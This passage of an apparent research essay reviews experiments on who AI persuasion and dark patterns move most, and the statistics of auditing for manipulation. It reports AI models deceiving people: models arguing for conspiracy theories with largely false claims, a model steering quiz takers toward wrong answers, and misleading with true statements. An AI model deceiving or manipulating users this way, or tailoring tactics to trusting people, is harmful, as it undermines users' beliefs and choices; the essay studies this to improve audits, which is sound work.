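The low end of that range may also overstate the effect. Among people who called their theory extremely important to them, the forest's median prediction was a drop of 9.7 points, but a direct comparison of the arms gave 5.8 (95% interval 0.3 to 11.4). For the most conspiracy-minded 5%, the median prediction was 15.4, while the direct estimate for the top 10% was 9.1 (2.7 to 15.4). The direct estimates are noisy, and the second comparison doesn't cover exactly the same people. Still, both predictions are closer to the overall average than the direct estimates are, as would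 happen if the forest shrank its estimates toward that average.

### Voters in Canada and Poland

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar conversations around elections. In Canada the AI argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The treatment effect is the difference in ratings between people who talked to an AI supporting one candidate and people who talked to an AI supporting the other. It was about 10 points in each country under the standard instructions.

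Lin and colleagues trained the Canadian forest on 766 of the experiment's 1,530 participants, excluding the half who talked to an AI instructed to avoid facts. The Polish experiment had 2,118 participants and four versions of the AI's instructions, and the forest used data from two of those versions. The forests took in 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, including age, income, education, religious belief, political views, everyday use of AI and general trust in AI.

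The most important trait was trust in AI in Canada, where people who trusted AI more were persuaded more, and age in Poland, where older people were persuaded less. Lin and colleagues label the analysis exploratory. They trained each forest on part of the data and estimated the effects on a holdout set. This stops a person's own outcome from influencing the prediction for that person, but it tests the forest only if someone compares the predictions with outcomes in the holdout set. The supplement's section on the forests doesn't describe such a comparison.

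The published plots show how the predicted effect changes with one trait while every other trait stays at its median. Unlike ordinary partial dependence plots, they describe a composite voter with median age, income and political views. If trust in AI changed the effect mainly for people at the political extremes, the plot for trust could look almost flat.

The samples are also small for detecting differences between subgroups. Among the 766 Canadians, the average effect has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If an analyst split them into a more trusting and a less trusting half, the difference between the two effects would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The effects would have to differ by about 5 points, half the average effect, to give a significant result in a single planned test. Detecting a difference is harder for a forest that chooses among 19 traits using only part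 of that sample, so a different trait could easily rank first in a new sample.

### Stories that people wrote with an AI

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, registered their causal forest analyses before collecting data. Their system helps a person write a short story about their own life under a future policy. The AI writes an opening based on the person's circumstances and suggests continuations, which the writer can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, 333 of the 1,007 participants wrote about a long wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding. In the second, 298 of the 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

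Of the other participants, one group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the same tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The study measured how close the issue felt to participants' own lives and which policies they supported. Writing the story increased closeness by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing. Its effect on policy attitudes was weak for science funding and substantial for satellites.

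The researchers fitted eight forests, one for each combination of two experiments, two outcomes and two comparisons, with 2,000 honest trees in each forest. They summarised each forest with a best linear projection and corrected for the number of traits tested. Only familiarity with the topic remained significant after the correction, and only for closeness compared with unrelated writing, where it did so in both experiments. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity reduced the effect by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.27 for satellites.

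The researchers had also named this trait in advance, predicting larger effects among people who knew less about the topic. In the science experiment, closeness rose by 1.09 standard deviations in the less familiar group and 0.52 in the rest. No moderator of policy attitudes remained significant after the correction in either experiment.

Among the traits that failed, a tendency to become distressed predicted a smaller effect on closeness in one forest and a larger one in another. Noise often produces such reversals, although the two forests also used different comparison groups. The evidence for age is stronger. In both experiments, closeness increased less for older people, by 0.21 standard deviations per standard deviation of age. Neither result passes the correction alone, but together they lie about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so age is a sensible trait to preregister in a third experiment.

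People's attitudes to AI, measured before the writing task, made no detectable difference in any of the eight forests.

### Predicting who reports a change of mind

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary random forest, which predicts outcomes, rather than a causal forest, which estimates treatment effects. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with one of four chatbots about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each conversation, they rated how far it had changed their opinion. The forest, trained on features of the participants and their conversations, explained 34% of the variation in these ratings. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor. In a separate regression, more trusting people also reported more change.

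Everybody in Talk2AI talked to a chatbot about their assigned topic, so there is no control group to show what people would have reported otherwise. Suppose trusting people would report a change of 60 after these conversations and 50 after a chat about cats, while distrustful people would report 40 and 20. Trust would then predict larger reported changes, even though the conversations would have affected distrustful people twice as much.

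Participants' conviction in their original arguments stayed mostly stable from week to week, which raises further doubt about the opinion ratings. Carrillo and colleagues suggest reading these ratings as a sense of having been influenced, which may differ from a lasting change of belief. Participants also answered the trust questionnaire before every conversation, so their later answers could reflect earlier conversations. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have liked chatbots more than those who left.

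Talk2AI therefore does not prove that the chatbots persuaded trusting people more than others. The word "only" in the paper's title needs even more evidence, since it implies that people without the susceptible profile were not persuaded at all. Researchers could test both claims by adding a group that discusses an unrelated topic and answers the same questions.

### Arguing with facts and arguing with lies

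In most of these experiments, the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Two research teams tested how much this mattered by telling the AI not to use facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that a debunking AI lowered belief by 10.9 points with its usual instructions, but by only 3.8 when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, avoiding facts cut the effect from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and from about 10 to 2 in Poland. They left these conversations out of their causal forests.

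Evidence may persuade different people than fear or flattery does. When Costello and colleagues reanalysed the first of the 2024 experiments, the treatment effect was 3.7 points larger for people who scored one standard deviation higher on open-minded thinking. The statistical support is modest, and these participants filled in the open-mindedness questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so the conversation could have influenced their answers. If the result is right, the AI had its largest effect on people who were good at revising their views in the light of evidence, and an auditor looking for people who are easy to manipulate would be unlikely to start with them.

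The published causal forest analysis closest to one on manipulation is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, the researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. In one study, they told the AI to use only accurate claims. In the others, it was free to lie and often did. In the fourth study, 40.7% of the claims Claude Opus 4.6 made when arguing for conspiracies were false, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the conspiracy and argued against it instead.

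The researchers fitted the forest to pooled data from all four studies. The estimated gap between the AI arguing for and the AI arguing against was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. The gap was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation of trust in AI and 4.2 points narrower for each standard deviation of AI use. More educated people were slightly harder to move. The researchers found no reliable link between the size of the gap and age, politics, religiosity or race.

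Inventing evidence is manipulation by most definitions, but this forest doesn't isolate its effect. No participant had a neutral conversation, so the gap between the two conditions combines the response to a case for the conspiracy, often a dishonest one, with the response to a mostly accurate correction. A trait can affect only one of these responses. Women moved 4.1 points more than men when the AI argued against the conspiracy, with no clear difference when it argued in favour. Costello and colleagues left out a neutral arm because earlier participants in such arms hardly changed their beliefs. That is a reasonable argument about the average, but it would have to hold for every kind of person before the forest could estimate who is susceptible to the lies alone. They report that people who trusted AI were easier to move in both directions.

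No published study appears to have used a causal forest to compare people who interacted with a manipulative AI with similar people who interacted with an honest or neutral one. The traits in the table below are therefore candidates to test in a manipulation audit.

| Study | People analysed | Comparison | Leading traits | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | 2,190 across both experiments | Debunking AI or neutral chat | Age, trust in AI, conspiracy-mindedness | Second |
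| Same, second experiment | As above | As above | Institutional trust, trust in AI, age | Second |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | 766 | AIs for rival candidates | Trust in AI | First |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Part of 2,118 | AIs for rival candidates | Age | Below age |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 1,007 and 894 | Writing with AI, reading, or unrelated writing | Familiarity with the topic | No detectable effect of attitudes to AI |
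| Costello and colleagues, 2026, AI free to lie in three of four studies | 3,996 | AI arguing for or against a conspiracy | Trust in AI, use of AI | Strongest trait |
| Carrillo and colleagues (not a causal forest) | 770 | None | Trust in AI | Best predictor of reported change |

### Whether trust in AI is a real moderator

The most direct test is in *Just the Facts*, where Costello and colleagues combined a new debunking experiment with the two from 2024. Before the conversation, all 2,594 participants had rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Each extra point of trust increased the treatment effect by 2.1 points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2), a result strong enough to survive a correction for testing dozens of traits. The effect was still 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust, so distrust gave only modest protection.

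This evidence is less independent than it sounds, because only 539 of the 2,594 people came from the new experiment. The other 2,055 were from the 2024 experiments, where trust had already stood out among many traits, so the estimate of 2.1 may be somewhat too high. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-wrote every study in the table in which a causal forest linked trust in AI to larger effects. Ashkinaze and colleagues, a separate team, found nothing.

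That null result is evidence against trust mattering as much in the story-writing experiments as in debunking, but mainly for the comparison with unrelated writing. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, one standard deviation of trust adds about 3 points to the debunking effect, or a little over a fifth of its average size. An effect of the same proportion in the story-writing experiments would be close to 0.2 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing and 0.08 compared with reading. With standard errors of around 0.08, the researchers would probably have detected the 0.2 effect in at least one of their two experiments, but would usually have missed the 0.08 effect.

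The null result is therefore some evidence against a general trust effect, but little against one limited to debates. The participants wrote much of the story themselves, so they needed to trust the AI less than someone listening to a chatbot's claims about the moon landing would. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured broader attitudes to AI, and a person can like AI without believing what it says.

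Trust in AI might also be a proxy for a general tendency to believe what one is told. Institutional trust ranked above trust in AI in the one forest that included it, but the Canadian and Polish forests did not include it. If people who trust AI also tend to trust doctors and newspapers, a forest that includes only trust in AI will attribute the whole difference in susceptibility to that variable. To separate the two, researchers could give people the same arguments from a human and from an AI. If people who trust AI were also more persuaded than others by the human, their susceptibility would not be specific to machines.

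The result for AI use can depend heavily on which other traits participants were asked about. Suppose trust and use have a correlation of 0.5, and the conspiracy forest's figures of +5.4 for trust and −4.2 for use come from a model containing both traits. An analyst who had asked only about use would then find an effect of −4.2 + 0.5 × 5.4 = −1.5 points and might dismiss it as negligible. One who had asked only about trust would find 3.3 points instead of 5.4.

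For the same reason, we can learn little about people from changes in the importance rankings. A trait can drop from first place because a questionnaire added a better question, because two related traits share the importance, or, in samples of this size, just by chance. Age ranked first in the first debunking experiment and in Poland. But in the new debunking experiment, a one-standard-deviation difference in age changed the effect by only 0.4 points, with an interval from about −3.3 to 2.5, and the forest fitted to 3,996 people found no reliable link. Older people may be harder to persuade in some settings, but the rankings don't show that this is true in general.

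Trust in AI is worth preregistering as a moderator in a manipulation audit, ideally alongside questions about institutional trust and AI use. With equal arms and a standard deviation of 20 points in scores, an audit would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a treatment effect that changes by 3 points per standard deviation of trust. If the true change is half that, it would need about 5,600.

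## Whether the usual categories of vulnerable people predict who is manipulated

Laws against manipulation often specify who counts as vulnerable, and the usual criteria don't include trust in AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if they distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The 2021 proposal listed only age and disability. A separate ban in the same article covers manipulative or deceptive techniques used on anyone.

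European consumer law has used a similar idea since 2005. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) explain in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* that a judge normally asks how a sales practice would affect an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. If the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could have foreseen this, the judge instead asks how it would affect an average member of that group. Aiming a sales message at vulnerable people isn't in itself unfair under this law, so the category has little practical force.

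### The case for naming groups in advance

Fixed categories are public, so a developer knows before releasing a chatbot which groups it must not exploit. Anyone can check a person's age or income before harm occurs, but a causal forest can produce scores only after an audit has exposed people to the manipulation. Lawmakers also chose the categories without looking at the audit's data, so the categories can't have been fitted to its noise.

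This last advantage means an audit needs far fewer participants. Suppose a category covers 20% of people, scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the AI moves the scores of people in the category 5 points more than everyone else's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an audit needs about 3,100 people if it tests only this category, about 4,200 if it tests three categories with a Bonferroni correction, and about 11,700 if it searches the 9,920 groups that 20 yes-or-no traits can define.

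The usual categories of vulnerable people are useful here only if they identify the people whom manipulation affects most. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments on dark patterns, which are website and app designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. These experiments compare a manipulative design with a neutral one, as a manipulation audit should. However, the designs are fixed, while a chatbot can adapt to each user.

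### An investment offer with four designs

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, asked people in the UK to review the website of BeanStocks, an investment product that the researchers had invented. Participants first answered questions about their age, income, education, financial knowledge and habits, so these are pre-treatment traits. After the review, a pop-up invited them to buy the product, supposedly as a thank-you. The software assigned each person at random to a design:

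- The neutral offer had equally clear buttons for accepting and rejecting.
- "False hierarchy" showed the reject button in faint grey.
- "Roach motel" offered no way to decline on the first two screens, only to accept or read more.
- "Confirm shaming" used wording meant to make people feel bad about saying no.

People who accepted reached a payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. They learned only afterwards that the product didn't exist. The researchers discarded a fifth design because its pop-up malfunctioned, which left 1,790 of the 2,252 participants.

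| Design | People | Accepted the offer | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 443 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| False hierarchy | 457 | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Roach motel | 439 | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Confirm shaming | 451 | 55.4% | 11.3% |

All three manipulative designs raised acceptance by an average of 14 points. At the payment stage, only false hierarchy had a clearly significant effect, so having to take a second step protected many people.

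Zac and colleagues then tested whether the effect on acceptance varied with income, education or age. Neither income nor education made a significant difference, and they conclude that susceptibility is largely uniform across these groups, which is more than their data can establish. By the published estimate, the designs would move a person whose income is one standard deviation below average about 5 points more than a person one standard deviation above, but the 95% interval runs from 5 points less to 16 points more. At the top of that range, the difference between the two people would exceed the average effect. For education, the estimate is almost zero, with a margin of about 11 points either way. The experiment gives good evidence that the designs work on people in general, but it doesn't rule out large differences between rich and poor.

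Each extra year of age added about half a point to the effect of false hierarchy and of confirm shaming, but took 0.4 points off the effect of the roach motel. When the researchers pooled the designs, age no longer had a significant effect because these opposite patterns largely cancelled out. They suggest that the roach motel exploits impatience, and the older people in their sample were more patient.

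I̶t would be easy to make too much of this.

Three traits and three designs made nine tests, and the p-values for age were all above 0.01, so none met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0056. The oldest fifth of participants also seemed less affected by false hierarchy and confirm shaming than the next oldest fifth, though the intervals are wide. Age is worth testing again, separately for each tactic.

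### Education and the identity-theft plan

An earlier American experiment seemed to show that education does matter. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) told a representative sample of people that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, free for six months and then $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The control group could accept or decline. In the mild group, the first screen had "Accept and continue (recommended)" already selected, with "Other options" as the only alternative, and people who still tried to decline had to state that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive group also faced up to three screens of alarming information, each with a ten-second countdown, and a question on which choosing "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

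| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 73 of 644 (11.3%) | 155 of 600 (25.8%) | 217 of 518 (41.9%) |
| Change in log-odds of accepting per level of education (standard error) | −0.11 (0.08) | −0.19 (0.06) | −0.17 (0.06) |
| Same, allowing for income, age, gender and race | −0.05 (0.10) | −0.18 (0.07) | −0.08 (0.07) |

Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that less educated people are more susceptible, particularly to mild dark patterns, because education significantly predicted acceptance in the mild group but not in the control group. But a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the relationship between education and acceptance differs between the two. The education coefficients, −0.19 and −0.11, differ by 0.08 with a standard error of 0.10, which is little evidence of a difference.

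The result looks somewhat stronger in percentage points, because the same change in log-odds changes acceptance by more percentage points when acceptance is closer to 50%. By a rough conversion, each extra level of education lowered acceptance by 1.1 points in the control group and 3.6 in the mild group. The effect of the mild design therefore fell by 2.5 points per level, with a standard error of about 1.4. This is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level.

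The analysis also leaves out the 65 people who quit partway through the aggressive screens and the nine who quit in the mild group. If education affected who quit, the people remaining in the aggressive group no longer match the control group.

In Luguri and Strahilevitz's study, personality predicted who accepted the plan but not who was susceptible to manipulation. Extraverted people and less conscientious people accepted it more often, including in the control group, so they may just have liked the offer more.

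### Personality and other later experiments

*Dark Patterns to Nudge Them All* (Schilling and Sergeeva, 2026) is a newer and more deliberate test of personality. It sets out a theory of which traits should make shoppers susceptible and tests it in a preregistered experiment with 964 people. But preregistration doesn't make up for the small sample. If an experiment of this size had two equal arms and about half of people made the choice, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a trait's influence only if each standard deviation of the trait changed the effect by at least 9 percentage points. Weaker moderators would often be missed.

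Three studies of privacy nudges, designs meant to influence how much people disclose, also looked for such traits. *Can privacy nudges be tailored to individuals' decision making and personality traits* reports that no psychological measure robustly predicted who responded, in either hypothetical or real disclosure decisions.

University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment by Strahilevitz and other colleagues, in which more than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic video-streaming site and made six choices about privacy. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as much as possible, but the dark patterns still got many of these people to give some of it up. The designs worked on rich and poor, young and old, and people at every level of education. That agrees with Zac and colleagues, but a design that works on every group can still work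 much better on one of them.

### How the findings on education can differ

The two main experiments may not disagree about education. Zac and colleagues estimate a change of 0.1 points per level of education, with a standard error of 2.1. The rough figure from the American experiment is −2.5, with a standard error of 1.4. The gap is about one standard error of the difference, so chance could easily explain it, although the two studies may have divided education into different levels.

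If the difference is real, the studies' designs could explain it in several ways. The Americans had to opt out of a plan they supposedly already had, while the British participants had to opt in and expected to pay at once. Zac and colleagues think their version is closer to a real purchase, and they point out that tripling the price had no effect on the Americans, who may not have believed they would ever pay. The American screens also required more careful reading, which could give educated people an advantage they wouldn't have against a faint grey button.

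Other studies did not measure whether a design changed people's choices. Zac and colleagues cite one that found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns, but a person can spot one and still give in to it. A European Commission study looked at whether people's choices contradicted their stated preferences.

Education might matter more among people who rarely go online, but few of them would have been in Zac and colleagues' experiment. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and the average digital literacy score was 77 out of 90. Someone who left school early but takes online surveys every week may have more practice with tricky web pages than a professor does.

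### The argument that everyone is vulnerable online

Helberger and colleagues think digital vulnerability is universal, because it comes from the relation between a person and a system rather than from a weakness in the person. They therefore think the search for vulnerable groups starts from the wrong idea. An online seller can observe each customer, test different approaches and build a "persuasion profile", an estimate of how well each kind of influence works on that person. Somebody who ignores flattery may respond to a countdown clock. By finding the right approach for each customer, a seller can make almost anyone vulnerable, including well-educated, middle-aged people.

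Zac and colleagues also draw on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who argues that everyone is vulnerable because everyone has a body, and on critics who find it patronising and stigmatising to label certain groups as weak. They also cite a large American survey by the economists Stango and Zinman, in which the typical consumer showed 10 of 17 common decision-making biases. Biases varied more within the most educated group than between the most and least educated.

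When effects vary widely within a category, membership is a poor guide to who is manipulated, even if the category's average effect is higher. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of users, and an AI moves them by 6 points on average, compared with 4 for everyone else. If individual effects in both groups have a standard deviation of 8, only about 28% of the most affected tenth of users would be over 65, so a safeguard for older people would miss the other 72%.

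The relational argument also suggests why a fixed test could mislead about who is susceptible. If shaming moved older people by 12 points and younger people by 2, and obstruction did the reverse, an audit of shaming alone would make older people look susceptible, while an audit of obstruction alone would make younger people look susceptible. A system that picked the more effective tactic for each person would move everyone by 12 points. The age results from the BeanStocks experiment hint at a pattern like this, but the experiment assigned its designs at random rather than adapting them to each person, so it doesn't test the theory directly. The theory is also hard to refute in its broadest form, because someone who resists ten tactics might still give in to an eleventh.

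Critics reply that a concept covering everyone can't help decide who needs protection most. For this reason, the lawyer Norbert Reich wanted to keep vulnerability separate from ordinary consumer weakness. Fineman herself accepts that the degree of vulnerability varies from person to person. The two positions are compatible if stated as claims about effects, because the CATE can be above zero for every kind of person and still be five times larger for some than for others. In the debunking experiments, for instance, even people who distrusted AI changed their minds, though less than others did.

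The same effect can also harm some people more than others. If a chatbot persuades two people to put £200 into a bad investment, the one who needed the money for rent is harmed far more. This difference in harm is a good reason to keep economic situation in the law, even if income turns out not to predict susceptibility at all. An auditor who finds no difference in susceptibility by income shouldn't conclude that poorer people need no extra protection.

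### What a search can add, and the traits it cannot see

A search can find groups that no legal list contains, including combinations such as older people faced with shaming, attitudes such as trust in AI, and temporary states. A person who has just lost a job, or who is looking after a toddler while answering a chatbot, may be susceptible this month but not the next, and a category like age can't capture that. The European Commission has recommended treating consumer vulnerability as dependent on the situation.

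A search for susceptible subgroups can only use what the auditor measured. Suppose an audit of 4,000 people includes 80 who lost their jobs in the past month. The AI moves them by 30 points and everyone else by 2. The questionnaire asks about age, education, disability and household income over the past year, but not about recent job loss. Of the 80, 60 are in the poorer half of the sample and 20 are in the richer half, and the other traits are unrelated to job loss.

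| Group | People | Recently lost a job | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 2.84 points |
| Richer half | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 2.28 points |

The gap of 0.56 points is less than half its standard error of 1.26. An audit would need about 160,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The audit would then correctly show that poorer people are very slightly more susceptible, but it would not reveal that the effect on some people is 30 points. No causal forest or rule search could do better with these traits, because the people who lost their jobs look the same in the data as thousands of others who did not.

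Auditors can ask participants more questions, including about recent events and moods, but this also produces more false findings. They can also read the opening messages that participants write before they are assigned to a condition, which may reveal a state the auditors hadn't thought of, such as a recent job loss.

The youngest person in the BeanStocks experiment was 18, and everyone in it could manage a long online survey on a computer. The weak results for income, education and age therefore can't be extended to children or people with severe intellectual disabilities, two of the groups that Article 5 most obviously covers. Neither a questionnaire nor a search of the same data can identify susceptible groups that didn't take part, so a category fixed in advance may be the only protection available to them.

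## What goes wrong when vulnerability is defined by the observed outcome

A search of audit data can find vulnerable people whom no law mentions, but it invites circular reasoning. An auditor might call participants vulnerable because an AI strongly influenced them, then say that the AI influenced them because they are vulnerable. This explains nothing, because "vulnerable" only meant that the AI had strongly influenced them. A medical student in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* makes the same mistake when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

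The problem is worst when the auditor labels individuals as vulnerable, because the auditor tends to pick whoever changed their mind after the conversation. Some of those people would have changed their minds anyway, as many participants in the DeepMind finance experiments did after only reading cards.

### What breaks the circle

A claim about vulnerability is informative when it could turn out to be false. "People widowed in the past year are more susceptible" meets that standard, because the auditor can identify such people before they talk to the AI and then check whether the prediction holds.

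A finding that widowed people are more vulnerable should hold in new people, since searching for subgroups exaggerates the effects found in the same data. It should also hold for other outcomes. If widowed people move further on a 100-point scale but are no more likely to sign a petition or hand over money, they may just use the scale differently. If the claim is about widowed people in general, it should hold for other AI systems too.

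A group that passes these tests still lacks an explanation. Philosophers discuss this gap in work on dispositions, which are tendencies that a thing can have without showing them. Their usual example is fragility. On a simple analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, but there are counterexamples in both directions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would survive a knock. An iron pot wired to a bomb that goes off when someone taps the pot would shatter, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a susceptible person may not move, and a person who isn't susceptible may move.

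Glass breaks easily because of its structure, which scientists can examine without breaking anything. Opium causes sleep because it contains morphine, which acts on receptors in the brain, so its "dormitive virtue" was a placeholder for a real explanation. A trait like widowhood only partly explains vulnerability. An auditor can use it to identify whom to protect, but it may matter because of loneliness, lack of sleep or sudden responsibility for the household's money, and each would call for a different safeguard.

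Dispositions also depend on circumstances. A glass that survives a knock may crack when someone pours boiling water into it. Likewise, a claim that someone is susceptible needs to specify the tactic and the system, especially if everyone is susceptible to something, as the theory of universal vulnerability holds.

### People near the end of a scale

Suppose an AI pushes everyone 20 points up a scale that stops at 100. People who start at 50 finish at 70, but people who start at 90 can only move 10 points. If 60% of older participants start at 90 and the rest at 50, their average effect is 14 points. If only 20% of younger participants start at 90 and the rest at 50, their average effect is 18 points. Younger people then look more susceptible, although the AI pushes both groups equally hard. A comparison arm doesn't correct this, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of this misleading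 gap more precise.

Counting people who pass a threshold creates different distortions. Akbulut and colleagues count someone as "strengthened" or "flipped" depending on where they began. Here is how their rules treat four people whom the AI moves by 10 points towards 100:

| First view | Final view | Rule that applies | Counted as moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | Must cross 50 | No |
| 45 | 55 | Must cross 50 | Yes |
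| 60 | 70 | Must cover half of the remaining 40 points | No |
| 85 | 95 | Must cover half of the remaining 15 points | Yes |

Any trait that goes with being mildly opposed, or already strongly in favour, could therefore look like a cause of susceptibility.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, encountered a scale limit in an experiment with 888 quiz takers. Each person answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

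People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Deception changed accuracy by more points (15.1 compared with 12.2), but accuracy could rise by only 29.8 points and could fall by 70.2. Relative to people working alone, truthful persuasion reduced errors by 41%, while deception reduced correct answers by 22%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest using questions that about half of people get right.

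Neither calculation is right for every purpose. But if a subgroup looks susceptible in points and not as a share of the room left on the scale, the auditor should suspect that the scale is producing the result. They can check by comparing people who started with similar views and seeing whether the subgroup still stands out.

Restricting who takes part also helps, though it doesn't remove the limit entirely. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75, so everyone could move at least 25 points either way. But in the first experiment, 16% of the people whom the AI argued out of a conspiracy theory lowered their rating by 40 points or more, which nobody who started at 30 could have done.

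### Extreme answers that drift back

People's answers also vary from day to day. Suppose their usual views average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and each answer strays from the person's usual view with a standard deviation of 10. Someone who first answers 90 probably holds a less extreme view and happened to answer high that day. Their expected second answer is

50 + [15² / (15² + 10²)] × (90 − 50) ≈ 78

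so they drift back by 12 points with no treatment at all. This is regression to the mean.

If an AI also lowers everyone's score by 5 points, people who began at 90 fall by 17 and people who began at 50 fall by 5. An auditor without a comparison arm would conclude that people with extreme views are more than three times as susceptible. A comparison arm would show that untreated people in the two groups fall by 12 and 0 points, so the auditor would correctly estimate an effect of 5 points in both.

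The conspiracy experiments had no neutral arm, but drift also cancels out of the gap between arguing for a theory and arguing against it. If a rating would have dropped by 3 points anyway, the drop adds 3 points to the apparent effect of arguing against the theory and subtracts 3 from the apparent effect of arguing for it. Drift therefore doesn't bias the causal forest's estimates of the gap. It can bias the separate results for each direction, including the finding that women moved more than men when the AI argued against a theory.

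Even with a comparison arm in the original audit, an auditor who flags individuals because they moved a lot is selecting them partly on chance. Suppose people move 4 points on average in a conversation, and the standard deviation is 5 for lasting differences between people and 10 for chance variation between conversations. Only a fifth of the variance is then lasting, so people who moved 24 points the first time would move about 8 on average in a second, identical conversation. A developer who gave them a useless warning in between could claim to have cut their vulnerability by two-thirds. To find out whether the warning works, the developer would have to give it to a random half of them and compare the halves.

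### Good evidence and lies can move people equally far

Suppose two people each think a claim has a 50% chance of being true. An AI shows the first person genuine evidence that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, they should now be 80% confident in the claim. The AI shows the second person evidence that looks just as strong, but the AI made it up. If they have no reason to suspect this, they should also move to 80%. The audit records a 30-point increase for both people, although the AI deceived only the second.

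How far a reasonable person moves also depends on how much they trust the source. If a listener thinks the AI is either passing on real evidence or saying things that carry no information, they should move 27 points if they put the chance of real evidence at 90%, and 9 points if they put it at 30%. Costello and colleagues found that people who trust AI moved further in both directions. We would expect this even if everyone reasoned equally well and disagreed only about how reliable AI is. The trust may still be misplaced, but these people would then need better information about the AI's reliability rather than training in how to reason.

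To separate people who are open to evidence from people who are easy to deceive, an auditor has to expose both kinds to truth and to lies. In this invented quiz, two groups do equally badly when the AI deceives them:

| | Change in accuracy, truthful AI | Change in accuracy, deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +20 points | −20 points |
| Group B | +5 points | −20 points |

An audit that used only the deceptive AI would make the two groups look equally vulnerable. But if they were persuaded to ignore AI, group A would also lose 20 points whenever the AI was right, while group B would lose only 5. Liu and colleagues' design could support this kind of comparison because each person who met a persuader faced both truthful and deceptive arguments.

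Fact-checking the AI's claims doesn't fully solve the problem. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the rise in belief it caused when promoting conspiracy theories fell from about 12 points to 4.6, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. Yet in the most accurate quarter of the conspiracy-promoting conversations, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. An AI can mislead with true statements by leaving out context, which researchers call paltering. Participants' ratings are no more reliable. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments higher when it promoted a conspiracy theory (4.11 out of 5) than when it argued against one (3.84).

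Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because some of the change it measures may come from legitimate persuasion. They also distinguish harm in the process, which occurs whenever an AI tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the person ends up worse off.

### The transaction test

Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *The transaction test*, argue against concluding that a design is manipulative because it works. A design that changes what people buy may have tricked them, but it may also have given them useful information or made a good choice easier. If regulators acted against every design that works, companies would have less reason to develop helpful ones. The researchers propose testing whether a design leads people to choices that are worse by their own preferences.

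Let M be the amount of money that a feature is worth to a person and p the extra price of the version that has it. The person chooses inconsistently if they buy the feature when M is less than p, or go without it when M is greater than p. With I as 1 for an inconsistent choice and 0 otherwise, a design fails the test if

E[I | this design] > E[I | plain design]

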